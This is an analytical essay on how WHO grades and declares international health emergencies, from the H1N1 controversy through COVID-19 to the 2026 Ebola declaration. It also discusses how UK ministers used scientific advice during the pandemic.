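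They criticized WHO for keeping the committee's membership secret. Anonymity might suit a one-day committee, they said, but this one had served for more than a year, and the secrecy had encouraged suspicion that WHO had something to hide. WHO had also lacked a thorough, open procedure for handling conflicts of interest. Five committee members and the adviser had declared potential conflicts, but the public learned of them only in August 2010. Chan had consulted just three of the committee's officers before raising the alert to phase 5, when she should have consulted the whole committee.

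Less than nine years before COVID-19 arrived, the panel warned that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or a similar emergency, and that tens of millions of people could die in one. This was its gravest conclusion, and it had little to do with the controversy. Only 128 of 194 states had answered a questionnaire about the surveillance and response systems that the IHR require. Of those, 58% had a national plan and as few as 10% had all the required systems in place.

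The review made 15 recommendations:

1. Help states to build the surveillance and response systems that the IHR require.
2. Improve the secure website on which WHO shares outbreak information with states.
3. Press states to give evidence for restrictions on travel and trade.
4. Give each state's national focal point enough authority and resources.
5. Prepare WHO's staff for emergencies that last longer than a few months.
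6. Reform how WHO appoints Emergency Committees and handles conflicts of interest.
7. Simplify WHO's pandemic guidance, including the alert phases.
8. Develop measures of severity and practise using them in every influenza epidemic.
9. Make technical guidance faster and more consistent.
10. Adopt a communications policy for the whole organisation, and admit mistakes.
11. Arrange in advance how vaccine will reach poorer countries.
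12. Create a larger reserve of health workers for emergencies.
13. Set up an emergency fund of at least $100 million.
14. Agree on how countries will share viruses, vaccines and other benefits.
15. Carry out a broad programme of influenza research.

The sixth recommendation was the main response to the conflict-of-interest dispute. The panel wanted WHO to publish each proposed member's name, background and relationships at the time of appointment. Members would serve on probation while the public commented, so the committee could start work at once. WHO would set clear standards for disqualifying people and appoint an ethics officer. The discussions would stay confidential, because the panel thought Directors-General needed candid advice. This is a good compromise, because outsiders can check who is giving the advice without making the advisers less candid.

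Member states acted on some of the larger proposals. They adopted a framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines in May 2011, but did not create a contingency fund at WHO until 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

### Was it a false alarm?

Flynn called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was". His report cited 17,919 confirmed deaths by late April 2010. That is a small number for a worldwide epidemic, but many poorer countries did very little testing.

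Researchers later tried to estimate the deaths that laboratory testing had missed. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and colleagues combined estimates of how many people fell ill and how likely the sick were to die, and adjusted for higher death rates from respiratory disease in poorer regions. They estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400), about 15 times the number of confirmed deaths. In 2013 Lone Simonsen and colleagues extrapolated from death records in about 20 countries to the rest of the world. They estimated that the virus caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009.

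These totals are no higher than those for seasonal flu, which kills an estimated 290,000 to 650,000 people a year through respiratory disease alone. But seasonal flu mostly kills older people, whereas Dawood's team estimated that 80% of those killed by H1N1 were under 65. WHO's reviewers cited figures that put the US risk of death at seven times that of a typical flu season for children and 12 times for working-age adults. People who died of H1N1 therefore lost many more years of life, on average, than people who die of seasonal flu.

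The pandemic was still far milder than many experts had feared. In August 2009 the US president's science advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of deaths. But governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be, and the early reports were frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

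WHO is more open to criticism for what it did once better evidence arrived. Klaus Stöhr, who led its pandemic planning until 2007, said that over the northern summer it failed to read the signs from the southern hemisphere, where it was flu season. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people understand risk, said that WHO had not communicated its uncertainty. He was less convincing when he complained that it kept to an estimate of two billion cases even though only one or two people per thousand in Australia and New Zealand had been infected. That infection rate was far too low, because most infected people never had a test. Blood surveys from 19 countries later suggested that roughly a quarter of their populations had caught the virus.

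### WHO's disclosure rules since 2010

WHO has since adopted much of what the reviewers asked for, including naming committee members while they serve. Amendments to the IHR that took effect in September 2025 also require the Director-General to tell all states who sits on a committee and what it advised.

In its statements on COVID-19 and mpox meetings, WHO has usually reported that an ethics officer reminded the experts to disclose any personal, professional or financial interests, and that it found no conflicts. The August 2010 list was more informative because it described even the ties that WHO considered harmless. Readers could use those details to disagree with WHO about Monto's consultancies, but they have to trust its judgement when it reports only that it found no conflict.

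Tedros declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026 before the committee met, so its members' industry ties could not have affected the declaration. They could still have affected the later advice to states.

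## How an international health alarm is graded and who raises it

Tedros declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026 before his committee met, which revived an argument about whether WHO should hear from its experts before it raises an alarm. Acting first saves time, but it means the experts can't catch a mistake before the alarm goes out, and it makes the alarm easier for governments that dislike it to dismiss as one official's opinion.

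People have also argued for years about how many levels the alarm should have. A single alarm is easy to understand, and nobody can delay it by debating which step an outbreak has reached, but it gives the same signal for a regional outbreak and a worldwide catastrophe. A graded alarm gives governments more information and can warn them sooner, but each extra step is something else for countries worried about their trade to dispute. WHO used six steps for influenza in 2009, then relied mainly on the PHEIC, a single yes-or-no alarm. Since 2025 it has had two levels for infectious diseases.

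### The six phases of 2009

The influenza scale in force when H1N1 appeared described how far a new virus had spread from animals to people and then around the world.

| Phase | What WHO had to find |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people |
| 3 | People fall ill singly or in small clusters, but the virus does not spread well enough between them to sustain an outbreak |
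| 4 | The virus spreads from person to person well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | The same virus causes sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It also causes them in at least one country in another region |

WHO divides the world into six regions, so sustained outbreaks in just three countries could be enough for phase 6. No phase depended on how ill people became. A new virus that gave most people a few days of fever would reach phase 6 by the same criteria as one that killed a tenth of the people it infected.

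There were good reasons to leave severity out. Laboratories can establish within days that a virus has reached a new country, but the death rate takes much longer to work out because the first patients doctors test are usually the sickest. The CDC had published a five-category severity index in 2007, based on the proportion of sick people who die, but nobody knew that proportion for H1N1 in the spring of 2009. Vaccine takes months to make, so an alarm held back until there was good data on severity would have come late.

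Chan tried to supply the missing information in her speech of 11 June 2009 by saying she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days. But she was also announcing the highest number on the scale, and many people naturally took that number as a measure of danger. WHO had encouraged this reading by describing pandemics on its website, until that May, as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

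Governments could also bargain over the phases. Phase 6 required community spread in a second region, which was partly a matter of judgement, and several countries pleaded with WHO to wait. Some had national plans or vaccine contracts that took effect at a particular phase, so a change of phase could cost them money. WHO later separated national action from the global phases (Zhang and Guo, 2025, *To tier or not to tier*). Its 2017 influenza guidance had four phases and encouraged each country to act on its own assessment of the risk.

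### What makes an event a PHEIC

The criteria for a PHEIC are that an event is extraordinary, threatens other states and may need a coordinated response. These criteria have no numerical threshold, and the IHR do not define "extraordinary". The IHR cover illness from any source, so the event could be a chemical or radioactive leak. The disease need not have crossed a border if there is a high risk that it will, according to Gostin (2019) in *Long past time WHO takes crucial step in declaring Ebola an emergency*.

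States use a lower test to decide whether to notify WHO. *Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions in the IHR's decision chart:

- Is the event doing serious harm to people's health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must report an event if it answers yes to any two of the questions in the chart. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. The Director-General considers the same chart when deciding whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but two yes answers do not by themselves determine that decision.

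With criteria this loose, a committee can easily start judging whether an alarm would help instead of whether the event meets the definition. This seems to have happened during the Ebola epidemic that began in the eastern DRC in 2018. The committee advised against a PHEIC at three meetings before supporting one on 17 July 2019, after about 2,500 cases and 1,700 deaths, according to Eccleston-Turner in *Ebola epidemic officially declared a global health emergency*. In June, after the disease had reached Uganda, the committee called the epidemic an emergency for the DRC and the region but said it did not meet all the criteria. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, explained that a declaration would bring little gain and could do a lot of harm, since other countries might close their borders.

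His fear was reasonable, but the definition does not include an alarm's effect on borders. Gostin, a specialist in global health law, welcomed the July declaration, made after a case in the city of Goma, but argued that the epidemic had met the criteria for many months. The IHR supports Gostin's view. If experts think an alarm will do more harm than good, they should say so openly, and the Director-General can weigh that against the medical facts.

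### January to March 2020

The COVID-19 committee faced a harder choice on 22 and 23 January 2020, because there were still fewer than 600 known cases, nearly all in China. Several members thought it was too early for an alarm of such a "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. Tedros said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

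Youngmee Jee, a South Korean infectious disease specialist on the committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that no PHEIC was declared because a declaration requires consensus and the members had not reached it. The IHR contain no such rule, and Tedros declared the mpox emergency in July 2022 even though nine of the 15 committee members opposed it. But if other members shared Jee's understanding in January 2020, those who wanted to wait effectively had a veto.

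By 30 January China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had reported a total of 83. Jee says the disease had reached five of WHO's regions and was spreading between people outside China. This time the committee agreed, and Tedros declared the emergency.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, later examined the delay. It was led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. In May 2021 it concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020. This seems right, since travellers had already carried the virus to several countries and China had confirmed on 20 January that it spread between people. The panel wanted future Directors-General to take a precautionary approach and declare an emergency earlier when the evidence was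 incomplete.

It is less clear how much the eight days mattered. The panel also found that many governments did little in the weeks after the alarm, and there is no particular reason to think they would have used an extra week better.

On 11 March Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, citing more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. He said the word did not change WHO's assessment of the threat or what countries should do. This was legally correct but confusing. WHO's formal alarm had been in force for almost six weeks, and a spokesman had told reporters in February that WHO had no official category for a pandemic. Jee noted that WHO had never set exact criteria for declaring a pandemic and had previously used the term only for influenza. Zhang and Guo trace Tedros's authority to the 2017 guidance, but that guidance was written for influenza.

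Jee expected the announcement to make little difference to what countries did. But Zhang and Guo report that a committee that reviewed the IHR in 2021 found that most countries substantially increased their response only after 11 March. The announcement was probably not the only cause, because Italy had already locked down its whole population and other governments could see its hospitals filling. Even so, WHO had reason to worry that many governments waited for an announcement with no legal force when it had raised the formal alarm weeks earlier.

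### Proposals for a middle level

Proposals for a lower level of alarm predate COVID-19. During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO did not declare a PHEIC until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. A panel that assessed WHO's performance suggested in 2015 that an intermediate level could engage other countries sooner, and a review of the IHR endorsed the idea in 2016. After January 2020, the COVID-19 committee and Tedros criticised the all-or-nothing alarm. Some states proposed a traffic-light system or a lower level based on severity or region.

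Zhang and Guo argue against all of these. They say that governments already receive early warnings through WHO's restricted website and public outbreak bulletins, and that a new label would not make them spend money. Even a full PHEIC over mpox did not get vaccines distributed fairly. They add that regional alarms could weaken the expectation that every country will help, wherever the outbreak is. The 2021 review also concluded that a formal intermediate level would have limited practical advantages and would not end inaction.

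The events of January 2020 can be used to argue for or against a middle level of alarm. If one had existed, the divided committee might have sent a formal warning on 23 January, a week earlier than it did. But it might also have found that level a comfortable compromise and stayed there after 30 January, when a full alarm was plainly justified. The resulting delay could have been longer than the week gained.

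Africa already has something close to a regional alarm outside WHO. The African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, can declare an emergency of "continental security", and it did so over mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO's declaration. In May 2026 it was consulting its experts about doing the same for Ebola, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS). So far the regional system seems to have added to the global alarm without delaying it, though two cases are limited evidence.

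### The 2024 amendments

WHO's member states began rewriting the IHR in 2022 and submitted more than 300 proposals. According to Zhang and Guo, one draft included an "early action alert" that would have let the Director-General issue information and non-binding advice about events below the PHEIC threshold. A later draft reduced this to "enhanced action advice", and the final text dropped it. On 1 June 2024 the states agreed to add a level above the PHEIC instead.

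The new level is the pandemic emergency. It applies only to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, and the event must pass all four of these tests:

1. It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
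4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international coordination, involving the whole of government and society.

The second and third tests correct the main fault of the 2009 scale. H1N1 would have easily passed the first test, but it did not overwhelm most countries' hospitals, so WHO could have left it at the lower level. COVID-19 clearly met all four tests by 11 March 2020. It arguably met them on 30 January, because the first three require only a high risk. But a committee that had struggled to agree on a PHEIC might well have refused to go further.

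The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the higher alarm, through the same procedure. Once he determines that an event is a PHEIC, he must also determine whether it is a pandemic emergency, and the Emergency Committee may advise on both questions together.

The higher level has few effects of its own under the IHR, and critics quoted by Zhang and Guo called it "a change that made no changes". Temporary recommendations remain non-binding, and the amendments do not let WHO impose lockdowns, close borders or require vaccination. The amendments do give WHO new duties to assess what medical products countries need and to help remove barriers to obtaining them, but these duties apply in any PHEIC.

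Zhang and Guo think these critics underestimate it, mainly because of a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Under that treaty, a pandemic emergency would trigger arrangements for sharing technology, distributing products and giving countries access to vaccines and drugs. Participating manufacturers would be expected to make 20% of their current production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But the treaty cannot open for signature until states adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. EconoTimes' *WHO Urges Pathogen-Sharing Rules as Congo Ebola Cases Reach 10,467* (2026) reported that states were still negotiating the annex in early November 2026.

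If the treaty takes effect, companies and governments will have much more at stake in whether WHO uses the higher level. In 2009, vaccine contracts linked to phase 6 made people suspicious of the experts. A treaty that links the supply of medicines to a pandemic emergency could do the same, even if its purpose is fairer access. WHO will therefore need to explain in detail why an event passes or fails each test.

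The 2024 amendments entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had another year because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the timetable. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines, said they first needed their parliaments' approval and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appeared to object on political grounds, mostly because they thought the rules would interfere with national sovereignty.

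Nothing in the amended rules supports the US health department's July 2025 claim that they would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The rejections create a more practical problem, because a state that has not accepted the amendments has not accepted the pandemic emergency as a category. If WHO's director-general declared one, that state could still follow WHO's advice, but its legal position would be uncertain.

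### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The Bundibugyo outbreak was the first PHEIC under the new rules. In its statement of 17 May, WHO went through the criteria one at a time. It considered the event extraordinary partly because the outbreak seemed much larger than the official count. At least four health workers had died, fighting made the area hard to reach, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. The cases in Kampala showed that the disease had already crossed a border. WHO also argued that countries would have to cooperate to find out how far it had spread and to control it.

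The statement gave no such reasons for ruling out a pandemic emergency. WHO probably judged that the virus had not spread widely within multiple states, since only two countries had confirmed cases and Uganda's two patients had both travelled from the DRC. But the first test also covers a high risk of wide spread, and it would have helped outsiders to know how WHO had assessed that risk.

The IHR are unclear about whether Tedros had to consult the committee first. If the affected states agree with him that an event is a PHEIC, Article 12 requires him to seek the committee's views only on recommendations. But it also lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider before declaring a PHEIC. Tedros relied on the agreement of the DRC and Uganda. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) treats his procedure as sound and stresses that he did not act unilaterally, because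 he had to consult both states. The more natural reading is that he could declare a PHEIC before consulting the committee, since the rule about agreement would have little purpose if he always had to wait.

It also means the shortcut depends on the affected state's agreement. Both governments agreed with Tedros, and WHO praised their frankness about the risk. A government that wanted to protect its trade or reputation could disagree, and after 48 hours the question would go to the committee. The government could not veto the alarm, but the Director-General might have to wait for the experts when speed mattered most.

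The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros on both points. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that its main aim had been "to support the decision" and to consider whether there was a pandemic emergency, according to Anderson (2026) in *WHO*. Her phrase points to a weakness in consulting experts after the alarm has been raised. Members who think it is unjustified will hesitate to say so once it has made headlines around the world, because withdrawing it after two days would embarrass WHO and confuse everyone. There is no sign that any member disagreed in this case, and the evidence for a PHEIC was strong.

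Tedros gained about two days by acting before a committee met, since that is roughly how long one takes to assemble. WHO assembled one within 48 hours in April 2009, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. But Anaïs Legand, one of WHO's Ebola specialists, thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Anderson reports that the standard local tests, designed for a more common species of Ebola, missed this one, and that samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could identify it. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' surveillance but does not replace it. Better tests in Ituri would probably have saved far more time than any change to the committee's procedure.

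WHO gave advice before the committee did. In a statement on 17 May, WHO told countries not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, and said that such measures had "no basis in science". It issued the formal temporary recommendations on 22 May, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). These were more detailed and in places more cautious. In them, WHO said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", and it advised countries to discourage travel to affected areas, which it had not done in the earlier statement.

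WHO also graded the risk by place, rating it very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world, and it matched its recommendations to these ratings. This gives a government much of what a traffic-light system would, without requiring anyone to agree on a new legal category.

Some governments ignored the advice. Within days the United States banned entry to travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The IHR allow extra measures only if they rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary, and a ban based on nationality is hard to defend on those terms. Aavitsland had feared this reaction in 2019. Such restrictions could make the next affected government less willing to agree to a rapid declaration.

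The epidemic was still growing when the committee met again on 18 August. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, but the members considered the rapid spread in the DRC to be "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). They advised that the epidemic was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, and Tedros agreed.

By the third meeting, on 17 November, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The only larger Ebola outbreak had been the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but neither had reported a new one since early November, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. On 18 November Tedros accepted the committee's advice to continue the PHEIC.

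Almost half of the patients with confirmed infections had died, a far higher proportion than in H1N1 or COVID-19. The criteria for a pandemic emergency include effects on hospitals and disruption, but they also require wide spread in multiple countries, so a disease can devastate one country without reaching the top level. Journalists now describe a PHEIC, which was WHO's highest alert in 2019, as its second-highest. People in the DRC could reasonably fear that donors will take "not a pandemic emergency" to mean the danger is moderate.

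According to Xinhua, WHO's updated recommendations of 25 November called for more intensive work in the parts of the DRC where cases were rising and for faster trials of vaccines and treatments. WHO also asked other countries to identify travellers who might have been exposed, but to avoid interfering unnecessarily with flights.

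## Where advice ends and political decision begins

Governments can ignore WHO's recommendations, as some did over Ebola, and ministers can turn down advice from their own scientists. Patrick Vallance described the British principle, in evidence quoted by Hallett, as "science advisers advise and ministers decide". A lockdown protects some people's health but disrupts other people's jobs and schooling and restricts their freedom. Epidemiologists can estimate how it will affect infections, but they have no special authority on how much unemployment is worth accepting to prevent a death, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly. GO-Science similarly argued in its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE's role did not include telling ministers what to do.

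Many sociologists doubt that anyone can separate advice from politics neatly. An adviser who judges that the evidence is good enough to act on has already decided which mistakes would be worse. Evans (2021), in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, accepts this but still finds it useful to distinguish a technical phase, in which people should act by scientific standards, from a political phase, in which they should act by democratic ones. The two phases can happen at once, and the same person can take part in both.

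Viewers of the Downing Street press conferences would have struggled to tell scientific advice from political decisions. Ministers and scientists stood side by side, and Angela McLean pointed out that nobody was there to represent the other kinds of evidence. If a minister announces a rule and a scientist then explains a graph, people will assume that the graph led to the rule.

### "Following the science"

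Ministers used some form of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 UK government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had first thought "good, they're listening to us", which in his experience did not always happen in government. He soon changed his mind, because the press, and possibly people inside government, took the phrase to mean that ministers simply obeyed the scientists.

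Critics objected that the phrase "following the science" hid ministers' own responsibility. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Inquiry in expert evidence that politicians had used it as a "shield" when their decisions were unpalatable. Helen MacNamara, then Deputy Cabinet Secretary, remarked that no politician would claim to be following the economics. Vallance agreed with her that many politicians were less comfortable with science. Senior officials often had little scientific training either. In 2019 Vallance and colleagues had found that only 10% of recruits to the civil service's graduate scheme, which produces many of its future leaders, had a degree in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine.

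Boris Johnson said he recognised after a conversation with Chris Whitty on 28 February 2020 that only elected politicians could settle some of the moral and political dilemmas ahead, but his government went on using the phrase.

SAGE's agreed statements covered a range of scientific opinion, and its advice changed as new data arrived, but the phrase "the science" also implied a single, fixed view. When a policy changed, the public could not easily tell whether the evidence had changed or ministers had stopped following it.

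Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the charge that scientists had borne too much responsibility. He said that they offered advice, which politicians considered before deciding. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, defended the wording used in public: "It was true to say that we were following the science." Swann may well be right about what happened inside his government, but the critics mainly objected to what the public heard. Leitch's defence is stronger when a government does what its advisers recommend, but that government has still chosen to do so and should answer for the choice.

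Politicians could have been more candid without much difficulty. On 23 April 2020 Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, told the public that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would also have to make careful judgements. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, said he tried to describe decisions as "informed by" science. Scientists also had a personal interest in the wording, since people who believe that scientists imposed a lockdown will blame them for it. Hallett thought the phrase "following the science" might have contributed to the abuse of advisers, though that would be hard to prove.

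### Political influence on the scientists

Political aides also attended the scientists' meetings. In April 2020 The Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings had been attending SAGE meetings. Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with him on the campaign to leave the European Union, attended with him. Downing Street denied that either man was a member, according to ITV News' *Dominic Cummings attended meetings of scientific advisory group, No10 admits* (2020). PoliticsHome reported that a Downing Street spokesperson said the two sometimes asked questions, or offered help when scientists mentioned problems in Whitehall. David King said in Research Professional News' *Outrage as PM's adviser outed as science advisory group attendee* that non-scientists had attended similar meetings in his time, but political special advisers never had.

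One person who attended SAGE told The Guardian that Cummings's interventions had sometimes inappropriately influenced the discussion. Another was shocked when he began taking part in February. Two accounts from a large group don't establish that he changed any of SAGE's conclusions. Hallett approved of officials attending as observers, as long as ministers still relied on the formal minutes and papers, because observers could tell absent decision-makers about the debate. But Cummings was the Prime Minister's closest political aide, and scientists may hesitate to criticise a policy in front of such a person. The government made this worse by keeping the attendance list secret, so the public learned from a newspaper that he had attended.

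Politics affected the modelling even without an aide in the meeting, because John Edmunds's doubts about what ministers would accept slowed the work on lockdowns in early March. If scientists leave out an option because they expect ministers to reject it, ministers never get a proper chance to consider it. Vallance, however, recalled a lot of work on restrictions in February, including modelling by Neil Ferguson which suggested people would have to cut their contacts by 75%. Edmunds was talking about detailed work on lockdowns, so both may be right.

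Ministers could have spared the modellers some of this guesswork by saying what they wanted. Vallance said that the advisers had asked several times what number of infections or deaths the government would regard as the limit, and that nobody would give one. The advisers knew only that ministers wanted to keep the NHS from being overwhelmed and to avoid overburdening people with restrictions. Vallance conceded that the question was very difficult. Few politicians would want to name an acceptable number of deaths, but ministers could more easily have told the modellers that no measure was off limits.

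Senior civil servants also objected to how Vallance gave his advice. On Sunday 15 March 2020, eight days before the first lockdown, he told a meeting with ministers that much stricter measures were needed. He then heard that the Cabinet Secretary and Chris Wormald, the top official in the health department, were "incandescent". Wormald later told him that the problem was how he had raised the matter, which should have gone through a proper process. Vallance still thinks he was right to speak. An adviser who waits for the correct procedure while infections are rising rapidly is not much use, and Vallance left the decision to ministers. He told the Inquiry that whether restrictions should be mandatory was a political question.

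### The circuit breaker

On 21 September 2020, SAGE warned ministers that over 90% of the population was still susceptible to the virus and that a failure to act would have "catastrophic consequences". Its paper, which is on the UK government website, listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown first among the measures to consider.

In an assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the advisers said that two weeks of much lower transmission in October could set the epidemic back by about four weeks. They had high confidence that the direct effect on deaths and severe illness would be moderate, and said that acting earlier would achieve more. This was good advice by the standards Hallett later proposed, because it gave ministers options, described the limits of the main one and left the choice to them.

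Ministers did not order the circuit-breaker that scientists proposed in September 2020. McLean called that month the "worst moment of the pandemic" because ministers failed to act, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. She did not remember Johnson saying anything when scientists put the idea to him on 20 September, at a meeting where he also heard from critics of lockdown. Treasury officials advised Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, to "push back strongly", and he later told the Inquiry that he was "never persuaded" by the proposal. BBC News reported his evidence that the alternative, regional restrictions, had wide support.

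In its November 2025 findings, the Inquiry accepted that ministers must weigh many factors and need not always follow scientific advice, but said that they must clearly understand their reasons for rejecting it and the implications. The September decision against a short lockdown did badly by this standard. The Treasury's briefing did not estimate the economic cost of going without one, and Johnson changed his mind repeatedly through September and October. SAGE had warned that some of the restrictions he introduced, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, were unlikely to work. England began a four-week lockdown on 5 November.

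The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that a circuit breaker could have shortened or prevented this lockdown. That is plausible but hard to test, because no UK government imposed one that early. Wales was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began its two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. It still had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations from August to December. The Inquiry blamed failed local restrictions, the late start and a hasty relaxation afterwards. Northern Ireland's ministers were advised to impose six weeks of restrictions but chose four, starting on 16 October. They later let the rules lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25%.

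SAGE expected a circuit breaker mainly to buy time. That time would have been valuable because vaccination began on 8 December, though in September nobody could be sure that it would.

### Eat Out to Help Out

Ministers heard the scientists' advice on the circuit breaker before rejecting it, but the scientists say nobody consulted them about Eat Out to Help Out, an earlier scheme that encouraged people to mix indoors. Sunak announced it on 8 July 2020. It took 50% off food and soft drinks from Monday to Wednesday throughout August, according to The Irish News' *Eat Out to Help Out protected workers from 'devastating' job losses* (2023). Diners used it for more than 160 million meals. It cost £849 million, far above the £500 million the Treasury had predicted, according to the Institute for Government's *The Treasury's attempt to repair Eat Out to Help Out's reputation*.

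The Treasury told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that its officials designed the scheme in May and June because they feared widespread unemployment if people remained reluctant to spend even where the rules allowed it. They relied on restaurants following "Covid-Secure" measures, which the government had drawn up with health and scientific experts. In effect, they assumed that any restaurant safe enough to open was safe enough to fill. But more customers can mean more infection, even in a restaurant that follows all the rules.

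Vallance also objected that the government had been telling people it was risky to spend time indoors with other households, and was now paying them to do so. According to openDemocracy's report of the hearings, he said he would have warned of higher transmission if anyone had asked him, and nobody asked Whitty or SAGE either. Even Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said he first knew of the scheme when Sunak made it public. The Institute for Government had already reported the lack of consultation in December 2020, and experts it interviewed called the scheme "epidemiologically illiterate", according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020).

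How much harm the scheme did is less certain. Vallance thought it was "highly likely" to have increased deaths. Sunak denied that it was responsible for the second wave and said it had prevented "devastating" job losses, BBC News reported. Some researchers have concluded that the scheme helped to spread the virus. The Treasury later told journalists that new data showed no link, but the Institute for Government considered the Treasury's analysis thin. The scheme lasted a month, while much of the economy was reopening anyway, so it probably contributed to the second wave without being the main cause.

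Johnson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had presented the scheme to him as a gamble, and that he doubted it had raised R (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023*, 2023). The first point is a serious criticism of how his government worked, perhaps more serious than he intended, because he could not weigh jobs against infections if he did not know there was a risk. His decision in June to reduce the distancing rule from two metres to one, with precautions, was debatable, but he made it knowing that the scientific advice still favoured two.

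The scientists did have almost four weeks to object between the announcement and the first discounted meals. But Sunak had already committed himself publicly, and persuading him to drop the scheme would have been much harder than persuading him to change it in June.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Advice can also fail because ministers or the public misunderstand the numbers. Modellers make forecasts, which estimate what is likely to happen, such as the number of daily cases in a week's time. They also produce scenarios, which estimate what would happen under particular assumptions. For example, a scenario might estimate how many people would need intensive care if the government introduced new measures next month.

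The 4,000 deaths a day shown on 31 October 2020 came from a draft worst-case scenario that assumed no countermeasures. The government used the scenario to help justify the second lockdown. Once there was a lockdown, that assumption no longer held, so a lower death toll could not show that the modellers had been wrong. Critics still treated the scenario as a failed prediction, and Ferguson recalled people calling modellers "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". British journalists had made much the same mistake with the figure of 65,000 deaths in 2009.

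The critics had some reason to complain. The data were old, and a worst case is a poor argument for closing a country's pubs and shops unless officials also say how likely it is. Most models also assume that people don't change their behaviour until the government intervenes, but many become more careful as infections rise. A short-term forecast of hospital admissions would have made a more persuasive case for the lockdown, and people could have checked it within weeks.

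Ministers found the concepts difficult too. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Vallance wrote these notes quickly at the end of long days, and he told the Inquiry that Johnson was not necessarily unusual. But the case for an early circuit breaker depended on doubling times. If infections double every ten days, a month's delay means eight times as many.

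The modellers tried to help by writing explanatory papers, and from January 2021 McLean often answered questions at the Covid-19 Taskforce's meetings. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said that politicians often asked for things no model could provide, and that modellers found it hard to explain their uncertainties clearly.

### "Informed by the science"

Hallett concluded that "following the science" had blurred the boundary between advice and policy and obscured ministers' accountability. She preferred "informed by the science", but admitted that this still leaves out the other considerations ministers have to balance. She also wanted governments to explain their decisions more fully and to prepare a short course on basic scientific and modelling concepts that ministers and officials could take at the start of an emergency.

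Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers and was also responsible for public health policy in the health department. He told the Inquiry that he seemed to be wearing "two hats". Hallett also recommended making the post an independent advisory role without management duties, so that ministers from other departments could trust that the advice did not reflect the health department's interests.

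The new wording will achieve little by itself, because a minister can say "informed by the science" and explain no more than before. It would help more if ministers said what the scientists and the economists had each recommended, and explained their own choice. McLean's complaint about the press conferences suggests an easy first step, which is to have a Treasury economist answer questions alongside the scientists.

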